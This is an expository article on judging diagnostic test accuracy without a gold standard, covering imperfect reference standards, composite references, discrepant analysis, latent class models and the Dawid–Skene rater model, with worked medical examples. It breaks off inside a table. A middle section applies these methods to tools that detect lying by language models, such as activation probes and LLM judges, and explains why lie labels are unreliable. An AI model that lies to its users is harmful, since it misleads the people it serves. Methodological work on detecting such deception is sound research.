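# Evaluating Diagnostic Tests Without a Gold Standard, and What It Implies for AI Truth Detectors

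## What goes wrong when a test is judged against an imperfect standard?

A diagnostic test sorts people into those who have a condition and those who do not. To learn how often a test errs, researchers give it to a group of people, use another method to establish who has the condition, and count the test's mistakes. For many conditions, the other method also makes mistakes. Laboratory culture misses some chlamydia infections, a swab can come back negative from a patient with COVID-19, and clinicians diagnose depression using symptom criteria, without a laboratory test to confirm it. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review by Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2019), included 209 articles on evaluating tests when a perfect standard is missing for some or all patients.

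People who build tools to detect when an AI system is lying face the same problem, since nobody has a definitive list of the AI's lies to check the tools against. The medical case is simpler and much better studied.

### The basic measures

The test under evaluation is the index test. The method that decides, for the purposes of the study, who has the condition is the reference standard. A gold standard is a reference standard that makes no errors. The US Food and Drug Administration regulates diagnostic tests, and FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) works through an invented example of 220 people whose true status is known:

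| | Has the condition | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index test positive | 44 | 1 | 45 |
| Index test negative | 7 | 168 | 175 |
| Total | 51 | 169 | 220 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition who test positive (44 of 51, or 86.3%). Specificity is the share of people without the condition who test negative (168 of 169, or 99.4%). The false positive rate is one minus the specificity. Prevalence is the share of the whole group with the condition (51 of 220, or 23.2%).

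Sensitivity and specificity need to be considered together. A test that calls everybody positive has a sensitivity of 100% but is worthless, because its false positive rate is also 100%. Both measures are correct only if the columns of the table are, which requires knowing which 51 people are ill.

### A perfect test with a poor score

Suppose that among 1,000 people 100 are ill. The reference standard has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 95%. It therefore finds 70 of the 100 ill people and misses 30, and it wrongly calls 45 of the 900 healthy people ill. The new test is perfect. Scored against the reference, it produces this table:

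| | Reference positive | Reference negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New test positive | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| New test negative | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 115 | 885 | 1,000 |

The perfect test has an apparent sensitivity of 70/115, about 61%, and an apparent specificity of 855/885, about 97%. The 45 cases it seems to miss are healthy people the reference wrongly classified as ill, and its 30 apparent false alarms are ill people the reference missed.

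The perfect test's apparent sensitivity falls much more than its apparent specificity, even though the reference classifies most healthy people correctly, because there are so many healthy people. The reference wrongly classifies 5% of the 900 as ill, and those 45 people make up well over a third of everyone it classifies as ill. If 500 of the 1,000 people were ill, the perfect test would have an apparent sensitivity of 93% and an apparent specificity of 76%, with no change in either test.

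According to the FDA guidance, adding subjects to a study narrows the confidence interval around an estimate but does not reduce bias. A study of a million people would still produce an estimate near 61%, with a narrower confidence interval.

During the pandemic, many studies scored new COVID-19 tests against PCR, a method that copies and detects viral genetic material, even though PCR had a high reported rate of false negatives. According to *A Composite Reference Standard for COVID-19 Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, this understated the specificity of the new tests, because when a new test detected an infection that PCR had missed, the result was counted as a false positive.

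Now suppose a different index test is the reference standard under another name, and makes the same errors on the same people. Its true sensitivity is 70%, but the study reports 100% for both sensitivity and specificity, which ranks a mediocre test above a perfect one. The FDA's guidance notes that "two tests could agree and both be wrong." It therefore asks companies not to use the words sensitivity and specificity when the comparison method does not qualify as a reference standard, and to report the results of the same arithmetic as positive and negative percent agreement.

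### When two tests err on the same people

Whether an imperfect reference flatters the index test or harms it depends largely on whether the two tests make their mistakes on the same people. Two tests are conditionally independent when, among people with the same true status, knowing one test's result does not help to predict the other's. Written as probabilities, with A and B for the two tests:

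P(A positive and B positive | ill) = P(A positive | ill) × P(B positive | ill)

The same equation has to hold with "healthy" in place of "ill".

If two smoke alarms in a house each miss one fire in ten because their batteries run flat independently, both will miss the same fire one time in a hundred. If they instead share an electrical circuit, and a fault in that circuit is what silences them, both will miss one fire in ten. The condition "with the same true status" is essential because the two alarms will agree almost all the time over a year even if they are conditionally independent, since fires usually set off both and ordinary days set off neither.

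In the FDA example, the same 220 people also take an imperfect comparison test, which misses 11 of the 51 ill people. The index test misses 7. If the misses were independent, both tests would miss about 1.5 of the same people (7 × 11 / 51), but in the example they both miss 6. Scored against the comparison test, the index test has an apparent sensitivity of 40/44, or 90.9%, which is higher than its true 86.3%. With the same error rates but independent errors, its apparent sensitivity would be about 78%. The investigator can't tell from the two-way table of results whether the errors are independent, and so can't tell whether the apparent sensitivity is too high or too low.

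Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, worked out algebraically how an imperfect reference biases a test's apparent accuracy. The apparent figures can be too high or too low, depending on the pattern of the reference's errors, and the errors can also cancel out. They consider underestimation the usual case and cite a hypothetical test whose true sensitivity of 98% would appear as 67%.

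Choosing tests that work by different mechanisms makes it more plausible that their errors are independent, but does not guarantee it. *Assessing the Accuracy of a New Diagnostic Test* (Alonzo and Pepe, 1998) gives the example of chlamydia tests that detect living bacteria, bacterial proteins, or DNA. All of them may still do worse on a borderline infection than on a severe one, in which case they would fail on the same patients.

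If researchers know the reference's own error rates, they can undo part of the damage. Sherwin (2022), in *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications*, derives formulas for this. In the example of 1,000 people, the true number of ill people follows from the 885 whom the reference called healthy:

(1,000 × 0.95 − 885) / (0.70 + 0.95 − 1) = 65 / 0.65 = 100

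That step needs only the reference's two error rates. Calculating the index test's true sensitivity from there also requires assuming conditional independence, which Hawkins and colleagues call "a highly questionable assumption in most cases". And without a gold standard, it is hard to see how anyone could know the reference's error rates exactly.

### The composite reference standard

If one reference test misses cases, researchers can combine several. A composite reference standard is a fixed rule that turns the results of two or more imperfect tests into a single diagnosis. The index test must not be one of them. Under the most common rule, a person counts as ill if any component test is positive.

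Naaktgeboren, Bertens and colleagues (2013), in *Value of composite reference standards in diagnostic research*, stress that the method is transparent and reproducible because the same results always lead to the same diagnosis. Alonzo and Pepe recommended it for chlamydia because culture and DNA tests are seldom positive in uninfected people. When false positives are rare, an "any positive" rule finds cases that culture misses and adds few false ones.

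When it does not hold, false positives accumulate. The table below uses the same 1,000 people and perfect index test. Each component test has the same 70% sensitivity and 95% specificity as the original reference, and the components err independently.

| Reference standard | Its sensitivity | Its specificity | Apparent sensitivity of the perfect test | Apparent specificity of the perfect test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
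| One test | 70% | 95% | 61% | 97% |
| Either of two positive | 91% | 90% | 51% | 99% |
| Any of three positive | 97% | 86% | 43% | 99.7% |
| Both of two positive | 49% | 99.8% | 96% | 95% |

The second component test finds 21 more of the ill people but also wrongly classifies about 43 more healthy people as ill. The third adds about 6 ill people and about 41 healthy ones. Each addition makes the composite more sensitive but makes the perfect test look worse at finding cases. If the composite instead requires both of two tests to be positive, it misses half the ill people, but almost everyone it classifies as ill is ill. In this population, that rule happens to bring the perfect test's apparent sensitivity and specificity close to their true values. If half the population were ill, the perfect test's apparent specificity would drop to 66%.

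In *Concerns about composite reference standards in diagnostic research*, Dendukuri and colleagues (2018) show more generally that adding tests to a composite can worsen its accuracy, and that the estimates it produces vary with prevalence, so studies from different places may not be comparable. Against the either-of-two composite, the perfect test has an apparent sensitivity of 51% when a tenth of the people are ill and 90% when half are. Dendukuri and colleagues also discuss a composite from a South African study of children with symptoms of tuberculosis, which counts a child as having the disease if any one of four results is positive: culture, smear microscopy, a chest X-ray or a skin test. They note that studies using such a rule typically treat it as free of error.

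Bias can also make the index test look better than it is, if the test and the composite share errors. Schiller, van Smeden and colleagues (2015) show in *Bias due to composite reference standards in diagnostic accuracy studies* that an "any positive" composite is guaranteed to improve on a single imperfect reference only if every component has perfect specificity and the composite is conditionally independent of the index test. They judge that chlamydia testing, for which Alonzo and Pepe had recommended the method, fails these conditions.

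Researchers disagree about what to do instead. Dendukuri and colleagues favour latent class models, which treat the true status as unobserved and estimate the error rates of all the tests together. Alonzo and Pepe had already objected that such a model gives no explicit definition of the infection, whereas a composite at least has one that anyone can check. The objection has force, but sensitivity measured against a composite is only agreement with a rule, and that rule may not identify the people who are ill.

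### Discrepant analysis

Discrepant analysis, also called discrepant resolution, is a cheaper way to correct for an imperfect reference. Everyone takes the index test and the reference test, but only people whose two results disagree take a further test, the resolver. The investigators correct the reference result wherever the resolver contradicts it, then calculate sensitivity and specificity from the corrected table. Microbiologists used the method widely in the 1990s to evaluate DNA-based tests. It is intuitively appealing because if a new test is better than culture, many of its apparent false positives will be infections that culture missed, so it seems fair to check them.

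In the FDA example, the index test and the comparison test disagree on nine people, who are then checked against a gold standard. Five are positive only on the index test, and all five are ill. Four are positive only on the comparison test, and of these one is ill and three are healthy. Correcting the table for these nine people gives a sensitivity of 45/46, or 97.8%, and a specificity of 174/174, or 100%. The true figures are 86.3% and 99.4%.

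The resolver gave the right answer in all nine retests. The remaining errors were among the other 211 people, whom nobody retested because the two tests agreed on them. Both tests were wrong about seven of these people, including six who were ill and had been missed. Retesting only the disagreements can turn them into agreements but not the reverse, so apparent agreement can only rise or stay the same. According to the guidance, tossing a coin in place of the resolver would also raise it.

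Hadgu (1996), in *The discrepancy in discrepant analysis*, brought the problem to wide attention in *The Lancet*. He argued that the estimates are biased upward even when a perfect test resolves the disagreements, and concluded that researchers should not use discrepant analysis to evaluate diagnostic tests. Lipman and Astles (1998), in *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis*, calculated the size of the bias and found that it usually favours the test under study.

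The same pattern appears in results from 324 patients at two clinics in China and Taiwan, which Alonzo and Pepe reanalysed. The index test was an immunoassay for chlamydia. Its sensitivity was 87% against culture alone, 92% after discrepant analysis with a DNA test as the resolver, and 83% against a composite of culture and the DNA test. Three patients account for the gap between 92% and 83%. One was positive on culture but negative on both other tests, so discrepant analysis counted that patient as uninfected. The other two were positive on the DNA test but were among the 294 who had tested negative on both culture and the immunoassay, and only the composite required that group to have the DNA test. If nine of the 294 had been positive on it instead of two, sensitivity against the composite would have fallen to 67%, while discrepant analysis would still have given 92%.

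Discrepant analysis raises the apparent figures, but Hawkins and colleagues point out that the resolved figures may still be nearer the truth than the unresolved ones. For the perfect test in the earlier example, a gold standard would settle all 75 disagreements in the test's favour and raise its apparent sensitivity from 61% to the correct 100%. But an index test that merely duplicates the reference also scores 100%, because it never disagrees with the reference and so nobody is given the resolving test. An investigator who sees a score of 100% after discrepant analysis therefore cannot tell whether the index test is perfect or only duplicates the reference.

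Regulators and reviewers have largely turned against the practice. The FDA guidance calls it "just a more complicated wrong solution" and says that an unbiased estimate requires the test used to settle disagreements to be a reference standard, and to be given to at least some of the people on whom the original tests agreed. Laboratories still retest disagreements, but some now report the results separately. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, an evaluation of a test for several respiratory infections at once, reports that a third test agreed with the new one in 55 of 86 disagreements, but leaves the original table unchanged.

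### Tests for lying in AI systems

A truth detector is any method that outputs whether an AI's statement is a lie, or what the AI takes to be true. Three kinds are common for language models. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes while producing its answer. A judge is usually a second language model that reads the reasoning many models write before they answer and decides whether it shows an intention to deceive. In the third kind, researchers ask the model a fixed set of follow-up questions after a suspect statement, and a classifier decides from the pattern of answers whether the statement was a lie. Each can serve as an index test. Its sensitivity is the share of lies it flags, and its specificity is the share of honest statements it does not flag.

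It is hard to decide which column of the table a statement belongs in, because a lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false. Researchers can often check whether a statement is false, as when a model gives Sydney as the capital of Australia, but they cannot observe what the model believed, and it is not entirely clear what it means to attribute a belief to a model at all. In practice they use a substitute, such as labeling every false answer from a model instructed to lie as a lie. This rule may label an answer a lie when the model simply did not know the correct one, and it may miss a lie when a model with a mistaken belief says something true while trying to deceive. The labels are therefore an imperfect reference standard, and their error rates are unknown, whereas the medical example had known figures of 70% and 95%.

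Researchers evaluating AI truth detectors could easily reinvent both medical repairs. A team that counts a statement as a lie whenever any of several detectors flags it has built an "any positive" composite, and false positives build up in the same way when lies are rare. A team that rereads only the transcripts on which its detector and its labels disagree, and then corrects the labels, is doing discrepant analysis. It never rechecks the lies that both the detector and the labels missed, so those are still counted as honest statements.

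## How can agreement between imperfect tests reveal their error rates?

A latent class model uses the agreement among several tests to estimate how often each one errs and how common the condition is. It treats each person's true status as an unobserved, or latent, category. Composite reference standards and discrepant analysis instead assign every person a diagnosis, and investigators then count a test's errors as though those diagnoses were correct.

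Agreement between tests can reveal their error rates because useful tests agree more often than they would by chance, even if their errors are independent. If illness is the only thing linking their results, it must account for all of the extra agreement. The amount of extra agreement then depends on how well each test detects the illness.

### The two-class model

The sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld introduced latent structure models in 1950 to study attitudes. Madansky's encyclopedia article *Latent Structure* describes one of Lazarsfeld's examples, the ethnocentrism of American soldiers during the Second World War. Nobody knew how to measure ethnocentrism directly, so researchers asked soldiers three yes-or-no questions, including whether most of the equipment used by the Allies came from American lend-lease shipments. In a two-class model of the answers, there are two kinds of soldier, each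 with its own probability of answering yes to each question, and the three answers are independent among soldiers of the same kind.

The philosopher C. S. Peirce had used a similar model in 1884 to measure the success of predictions, as Leo Goodman notes in his chapter of Hagenaars and McCutcheon's *Applied Latent Class Analysis* (2002). Goodman says the models weren't practical for most researchers until better statistical methods appeared in the last quarter of the twentieth century.

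In the medical version, patients replace the soldiers, tests replace the questions, and the two classes are the ill and the healthy. Let p be the prevalence, Se a test's sensitivity and F its false positive rate. The probability that a person is positive on all three tests is then:

P(+ + +) = p × Se₁ × Se₂ × Se₃ + (1 − p) × F₁ × F₂ × F₃

The first term covers ill people, whose results are all correct, and the second covers healthy people, whose results are all wrong. For a negative result, 1 − Se replaces Se and 1 − F replaces F. Three tests can give eight patterns of results, so there are eight such equations. Multiplying the probabilities within each class is valid only if the tests are conditionally independent.

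Investigators can estimate the left-hand side of each equation by counting the people who show each pattern. They then look for the values of p, Se and F that make the observed counts most probable, a procedure called maximum likelihood.

### Counting the unknowns

Two tests given to one population do not provide enough information to determine their error rates. They sort people into four groups, and since the four counts must add up to the total, only three are free to vary. But there are five unknowns: two sensitivities, two specificities and the prevalence.

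The table in the previous section's invented study of 1,000 people came from a perfect new test, a reference with 70% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and a prevalence of 10%. But a perfect reference, a new test with 61% sensitivity and 97% specificity, and a prevalence of 11.5% would produce the same table. So would infinitely many combinations in which both tests make errors, and a larger study would not help distinguish them.

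Each additional test adds two unknowns but doubles the number of possible patterns. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, set out the resulting count for one population:

| Number of tests | Unknowns | Free frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 9 | 15 |
| 5 | 11 | 31 |

With one or two tests, investigators have to assume some of the values, such as the reference's error rates in the previous section's correction formulas. Estimating all the unknowns takes at least three tests. With only three, no data are left to check the model, because its seven unknowns can usually be set to match the seven frequencies exactly, even if its assumptions are false.

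Four tests give six more independent frequencies than the two-class model has unknowns, which makes it possible to check the model's fit. Goodman analyzes the answers of 216 people to four questions about conflicts between social roles. A model in which the four answers are unrelated fits badly. Its chi-square statistic, which measures the mismatch between predicted and observed counts, is 104, when about 11 would be expected if the model were correct. The two-class model has a statistic of 2.7, when about 6 would be expected. However, a three-class model with fewer unknowns fits equally well, so the good fit does not show that there are two kinds of people. Walter and Irwig also warn that checks of fit may have little power to detect a false assumption.

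### Solving for three tests

Pepe and Janes (2007), in *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance*, derived formulas that turn the results of three tests directly into error rates. The starting point is the covariance of two tests, which is the share of people positive on both, minus the share that would be positive on both if the results were unrelated:

cov₁₂ = P(1 and 2 positive) − P(1 positive) × P(2 positive)

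Under the two-class model, these probabilities are:

P(1 positive) = p × Se₁ + (1 − p) × F₁

P(1 and 2 positive) = p × Se₁ × Se₂ + (1 − p) × F₁ × F₂

Substituting them into the definition and simplifying gives:

cov₁₂ = p(1 − p) × (Se₁ − F₁) × (Se₂ − F₂)

The difference Se − F equals sensitivity + specificity − 1 and is usually written J. It is 1 for a perfect test and 0 for a coin toss. The covariance of any two tests is therefore p(1 − p) times the product of their J values.

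Three tests provide three covariances. Multiplying the two that involve test 1 and dividing by the one that does not cancels J₂ and J₃:

cov₁₂ × cov₁₃ / cov₂₃ = p(1 − p) × J₁²

A test thus gets a high J if it agrees strongly with the other two, relative to how strongly they agree with each other. The prevalence is still mixed in with J₁, and separating them requires the three-way association. To calculate it, score each result as 1 or 0, subtract the share of people who are positive on that test, multiply the three differences for each person, and average over everybody. Under the model, this average, m₁₂₃, equals p(1 − p)(1 − 2p) × J₁ × J₂ × J₃. Dividing it by the square root of the product of the three covariances removes every J, provided that all three are positive:

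V = m₁₂₃ / √(cov₁₂ × cov₁₃ × cov₂₃) = (1 − 2p) / √(p(1 − p))

p = ½ × (1 − V / √(V² + 4))

In a 2005 working-paper version, *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*, Pepe and Janes called it intriguing that the prevalence estimate depends only on V and said they had no intuitive explanation. One explanation is that V is the skewness, or lopsidedness, of the unobserved status. If half the people are ill, the ill and healthy groups are equal in size and V is zero. As the illness becomes rarer, the positive results cluster in a smaller group and V grows.

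Once p and J are known, a test's sensitivity equals the share of people who test positive plus (1 − p) × J, and its false positive rate equals that share minus p × J.

Suppose that the 1,000 people also take a blood test with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, which errs independently of the reference. The investigator sees only these counts:

| New test | Reference | Blood test | People |
|---|---|---|---|
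| + | + | + | 56 |
| + | + | − | 14 |
| + | − | + | 24 |
| + | − | − | 6 |
| − | + | + | 9 |
| − | + | − | 36 |
| − | − | + | 171 |
| − | − | − | 684 |

The new test is positive for 100 people, the reference for 115 and the blood test for 260. The new test and the reference are both positive for 70 people, so their covariance is 0.070 − 0.100 × 0.115 = 0.0585. The same calculation gives 0.0540 for the new test and the blood test, and 0.0351 for the reference and the blood test. For the new test, p(1 − p) × J² is therefore 0.0585 × 0.0540 / 0.0351 = 0.09.

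The three-way average is 0.02808, so V is 2.67 and p is 0.10. Since p(1 − p) is also 0.09, the new test has a J of 1, and its sensitivity and specificity are both 100%. The reference has a J of 0.65, so its sensitivity is 0.115 + 0.9 × 0.65 = 70% and its false positive rate is 0.115 − 0.1 × 0.65 = 5%. These answers are all correct, whereas scoring the new test against the reference alone gave it an apparent sensitivity of 61%.

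The calculation works because the example satisfies the assumptions. Pepe and Janes stress that the formulas have no basis when the tests share errors. The calculation can also fail even when there are as many frequencies as unknowns. If the blood test were a coin toss, its covariances with the other two tests would be zero, and calculating J for the new test would require dividing zero by zero.

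### Two tests in two populations

Many studies have only two tests. *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) showed that two are enough if investigators give both to people from two populations with different prevalence. Each population supplies three free frequencies. If each test has the same error rates in both populations, the six frequencies match the six unknowns (two sensitivities, two specificities and two prevalences). The tests must also be conditionally independent given a person's true disease status.

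The second population helps because the share of people who test positive is F + p × J, where p is the prevalence. If F and J are the same in both populations, that share differs between them by J times the difference in prevalence. Dividing one test's difference by the other's gives the ratio of their J values, which a single population could not provide. If the two prevalences are equal, both differences are zero and the second population only increases the sample size.

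Hui and Walter applied the method to two tests for tuberculosis, the established Mantoux test and the newer Tine test. The data came from a school district in the southern United States and from the Missouri State Sanatorium:

| | School district | Sanatorium |
|---|---|---|
| Both tests positive | 14 | 887 |
| Only Mantoux positive | 4 | 31 |
| Only Tine positive | 9 | 37 |
| Both tests negative | 528 | 367 |
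| Total | 555 | 1,322 |

On each test, the share of positives is about 66 percentage points higher in the sanatorium, so the two J values must be almost equal. The full solution puts the prevalence at 2.7% in the school district and 71.7% in the sanatorium, and gives these error rates:

| | Mantoux | Tine |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 96.6% | 96.9% |
| Specificity | 99.3% | 98.4% |

An older shortcut, which Hui and Walter credit to Greenberg and Jekel, gives nearly the same error rates for the Tine test as their model. It treats the Mantoux test as perfect, but uses only the school district to estimate false positives and only the sanatorium to estimate misses. Of the 537 people in the school district who tested negative on Mantoux, 9 tested positive on Tine, a false positive rate of 1.7%, compared with 1.6% from the model. Of the 918 people in the sanatorium who tested positive on Mantoux,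 31 tested negative on Tine, a miss rate of 3.4%, compared with 3.1% from the model. The shortcut works because almost everyone in the first population is healthy and most people in the second are infected. Hui and Walter's method does not need such extreme populations.

They checked their results against 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by culture. Among these patients, the Mantoux test missed 3.0% and the Tine test 3.3%, compared with model estimates of 3.4% and 3.1%. The differences are well within the margin of error. This agreement is encouraging, but the patients came from the same sanatorium study that supplied the second population, and the comparison tested only the estimated rates of missed infections. Nobody did a similar check of the estimated specificities.

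Hui and Walter considered it reasonable to assume independent errors for tests with "unrelated bases", such as an X-ray and a blood test. Their own two tests do not fit that description, because both are tuberculin skin tests on the arm, read as positive if there is a hardened swelling above a certain size after 48 hours. An infected person whose skin does not react to tuberculin would test negative on both. If there were many such people, the model would classify most of them as healthy and overestimate the sensitivity of both tests. The figures from the culture-proven patients suggest that this was not a large problem in the sanatorium.

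### The mirror image

The tuberculosis data have another solution that fits just as well, which swaps the names of the two classes. In it, 97.3% of the people in the school district and 28.3% of those in the sanatorium are infected. The Mantoux test is positive for 0.7% of infected people and 96.6% of healthy ones, and the Tine test is similarly reversed. Every set of estimates has such a twin because nothing in the equations identifies which class is ill. In the three-test example, the twin has a prevalence of 90% and a new test that is always wrong.

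In *Bayesian identifiability and misclassification in multinomial data*, Swartz, Haitovsky and colleagues (2004) call this a permutation-type nonidentifiability. The number of ways to shuffle the class names grows with the number of classes, from 2 for two classes to 6 for three and 120 for five. The problem can affect results without anyone noticing. A Bayesian analysis combines the data with a prior judgment of how plausible each possible value is. If a two-class analysis treats a solution and its mirror image as equally plausible and averages over both, it will estimate the prevalence at 50% whatever the data.

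Outside knowledge has to settle the matter. Hui and Walter require the established test's two error rates to add up to less than one, which means the test is positive more often among the ill than among the healthy. They consider this reasonable for any standard test of practical value. Knowing it for one test is enough, because any test that covaries positively with that one must point in the same direction. For more than two classes, Swartz and colleagues propose several constraints, including that a person in any class is more likely to receive the correct label than any particular wrong one.

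### Rare conditions and weak tests

Even when unlimited data would give the right answer, estimates from a study of realistic size may be far from it. The estimates depend on the covariances between tests, and the covariance between two tests, p(1 − p) × J₁ × J₂, is small if the condition is rare or the tests are weak. The formulas also divide one covariance by another, which magnifies sampling error when the divisor is close to zero.

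In the example of 1,000 people, the covariance of the reference and the blood test is 0.035, about six times its standard error. If the prevalence were 1% instead of 10%, the covariance would be 0.0039, with a standard error of 0.0033. It would then be negative by chance in roughly one study in ten, and the formula for the new test's J would require the square root of a negative number.

Walter and Irwig report a real case with three readers of chest X-rays. The readers independently examined films of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills, looking for thickening of the pleura, the membrane around the lungs. All three called 1,513 of the films negative and 34 positive, and they disagreed about the rest. The model puts the prevalence at 5.4% and gives these estimates, with standard errors in brackets:

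| | Reader 1 | Reader 2 | Reader 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 1.1% (0.4) | 3.5% (0.5) | 1.0% (0.3) |
| Share of cases missed | 23.5% (11.2) | 35.6% (17.1) | 25.1% (11.9) |

The false positive rates are precise because about 1,600 of the men were healthy. The first reader's miss rate is much less certain, plausibly anywhere from 2% to 45%, because only about 91 men had thickened pleura and nobody knew which ones. An investigator who did know could have estimated that miss rate just as precisely from only 14 men with the condition.

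For comparison, Walter and Irwig also treated the majority verdict on each film as correct. This gives lower miss rates (14.5%, 25.0% and 15.8%) because a case that two of the readers missed counts as healthy.

Weak tests can make the estimates much less precise. Madansky calculated the precision for three yes-or-no questions that barely distinguish two classes. Three-quarters of the people belong to the first class. Half of that class say yes to the first question, compared with a quarter of the second class. The shares are one-third and two-thirds for the second question, and one-third and one-quarter for the third. The variance of the estimated class share is 1,115 divided by the number of people. Estimating the share with a standard error of five percentage points would therefore take about 446,000 people, compared with 75 if each person's class were known.

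Madansky also worked through a sample of 40 people whose answers matched the model's expected counts as closely as whole numbers allow. Rounding alone caused the estimated share of the first class to be 23% instead of 75%.

In the tuberculosis study, accurate tests and a large number of infected people made the estimated miss rates precise. About 960 people in the two populations combined were infected, and the standard errors of the estimates were 0.6 and 0.7 percentage points. Knowing for certain who was infected would have lowered them only to about 0.6, because the results of two tests that are each right more than 96% of the time leave little doubt about most people's status. Adding a population in which the condition is common can therefore compensate for its rarity elsewhere, but only if the tests have the same error rates in both populations.

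### Culture as a test for melioidosis

Melioidosis is an often fatal bacterial infection found in Southeast Asia and northern Australia. The standard diagnostic test is culture, which means growing the bacterium from a patient's blood, urine, pus or other samples. A positive culture is convincing, because the bacterium does not normally live in healthy people. But experienced doctors often diagnosed melioidosis in patients whose cultures were negative, and nobody knew how many cases culture missed.

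Limmathurotsakul, Jamsen and colleagues (2010), in *Defining the True Sensitivity of Culture for the Diagnosis of Melioidosis*, applied latent class models to 320 patients with suspected melioidosis at a hospital in northeast Thailand. Each patient had a culture and four antibody tests. Culture was positive for 119 patients (37%). The researchers fixed culture's specificity at 100% and estimated the other parameters.

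A model that assumed all five tests were conditionally independent estimated culture's sensitivity at 60.9%. It fitted poorly, predicting that 49 patients would be positive on every test when 69 were. The researchers therefore chose a model that allowed the antibody tests to be correlated among infected patients. Culture's estimated sensitivity barely changed, at 60.2% (95% interval 51.7% to 68.5%). The estimated prevalence was 61.6%, or about 197 infected patients instead of 119.

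The new estimates also changed the assessment of the antibody tests. When judged against culture, one ELISA had a specificity of 73%, and only 65% of its positive results appeared to be correct. Under the final model, both figures rose to 98%, because most of its apparent false alarms were infections that culture had probably missed. Limmathurotsakul and colleagues concluded that a test with no apparent clinical use could confirm the disease with high accuracy, although none of the tests could reliably rule it out.

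They compared the estimated prevalence with the patients' medical records. Besides the 119 patients with positive cultures, 34 probably had melioidosis, nearly all of them because an ultrasound scan showed characteristic abscesses in the liver or spleen. Another 83 possibly had it, because they had either improved on suitable antibiotics or died before they could show improvement. The true prevalence could therefore be between 48% and 74%. This range is wide, so it is only a weak check on the estimate of 61.6%, but the records support the main finding without relying on the model. Culture found 78% of infections (119 of 153) if only the probable cases were real, and 50% (119 of 236) if all the possible cases were real as well.

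Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023) reanalyzed the same data in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, using six models with different assumptions about which tests may be correlated, and in which patients. Four of the models put culture's sensitivity between 60% and 62%. The other two gave 67% and 74%, and the model that gave 67% predicted the data slightly better than the rest. The estimate therefore depends on the model, but in all six models, culture misses at least a quarter of infections.

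A negative culture is therefore a poor reason to withhold treatment. Melioidosis killed 45% of patients in that part of Thailand, and Limmathurotsakul and colleagues proposed that everyone suspected of having it should start intravenous antibiotics at once, and stop or switch only if another diagnosis emerged or melioidosis began to seem unlikely. A later review, *Burden and Risk Factors of Melioidosis in Southeast Asia*, still calls culture the gold standard, but gives its sensitivity as 60% and recommends repeating it in patients with strong signs of the infection.

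## How does the Dawid–Skene method score raters when nobody has the answers?

Clinicians who question or examine the same patient often record different things, and a hospital may have no way to tell which is right. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents a method for this problem. It estimates how often each clinician makes each kind of error and, at the same time, how probable each possible answer is for each patient.

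The Dawid–Skene method uses the latent class model from the previous section, with people instead of tests and any number of classes instead of two. *Data coding and diagnostic accuracy models*, part of the manual for the statistical programming language Stan, uses the same equations for a doctor reading an X-ray, a researcher labeling tweets and a laboratory test. A rater can be anyone or anything that assigns items to categories.

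### A table of error rates for each rater

A sensitivity and a specificity describe a rater completely when there are two categories, but with more categories it also matters which wrong answer the rater gives. Each rater therefore needs a table with one row for every true category and one column for every possible answer. The table below describes an anaesthetist who rated patients' health before surgery on a scale from 1 to 4. The estimates come from *Maximum likelihood estimation of reviewers' acumen in central review setting* (Zhao, Boyett and colleagues, 2011), which used a variant of the method.

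| True category | Rated 1 | Rated 2 | Rated 3 | Rated 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 21% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 5% | 65% | 30% | 0% |
| 3 | 0% | 0% | 61% | 39% |
| 4 | 1% | 7% | 4% | 89% |

The diagonal holds the correct answers. For patients in the first three categories, nearly all of this anaesthetist's errors are one step too high. A 4 from this anaesthetist is therefore weaker evidence than it appears, and a 1 is stronger.

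A simple agreement rate would not show this. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014) point out in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* that agreement measures do not distinguish one rater from another.

Each row adds up to 100%, so a table for K categories has K × (K − 1) free numbers, or 2 for two categories, 12 for four and 20 for five. The model assumes that each rater's table is the same for every item, and that raters' errors are independent among items with the same true category.

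### The algorithm

Counting would give the error tables if the true categories were known, and Bayes' rule would give the probability of each true category if the error tables were known. Dawid and Skene knew neither, so they started from a guess and alternated between the two calculations. This is an example of the expectation–maximization (EM) algorithm, a general procedure for maximum likelihood estimation when some data are missing.

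**Step 1: guess the true categories.** Let T(i, c) be the current probability that item i belongs to category c. The usual starting value is the share of votes:

T(i, c) = ratings of item i that equal c / all ratings of item i

A simpler start gives the majority answer a probability of 1 and the others 0.

**Step 2: estimate the error tables.** Let e(r, c, a) be the probability that rater r gives answer a to an item whose true category is c. If each rater rates each item once, then:

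e(r, c, a) = sum of T(i, c) over the items that r rated a / sum of T(i, c) over all items that r rated

This is ordinary counting, except that an item with a 70% probability of belonging to category c counts as 0.7 of an item. The prevalence of category c, p(c), is the average of T(i, c) over all items.

**Step 3: recompute the probabilities.** For each item and each category, multiply the prevalence by the probability of every answer the raters gave:

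S(i, c) = p(c) × e(1, c, answer of rater 1) × e(2, c, answer of rater 2) × …

T(i, c) = S(i, c) / sum of S(i, c′) over all categories c′

**Step 4: repeat** steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

The previous section's example of 1,000 people shows the steps at work. The raters are the new test, the reference and the blood test, and the simpler majority start counts 103 people as ill. The estimates then change as follows:

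| | Prevalence | Sensitivity of new test | Sensitivity of reference | Sensitivity of blood test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
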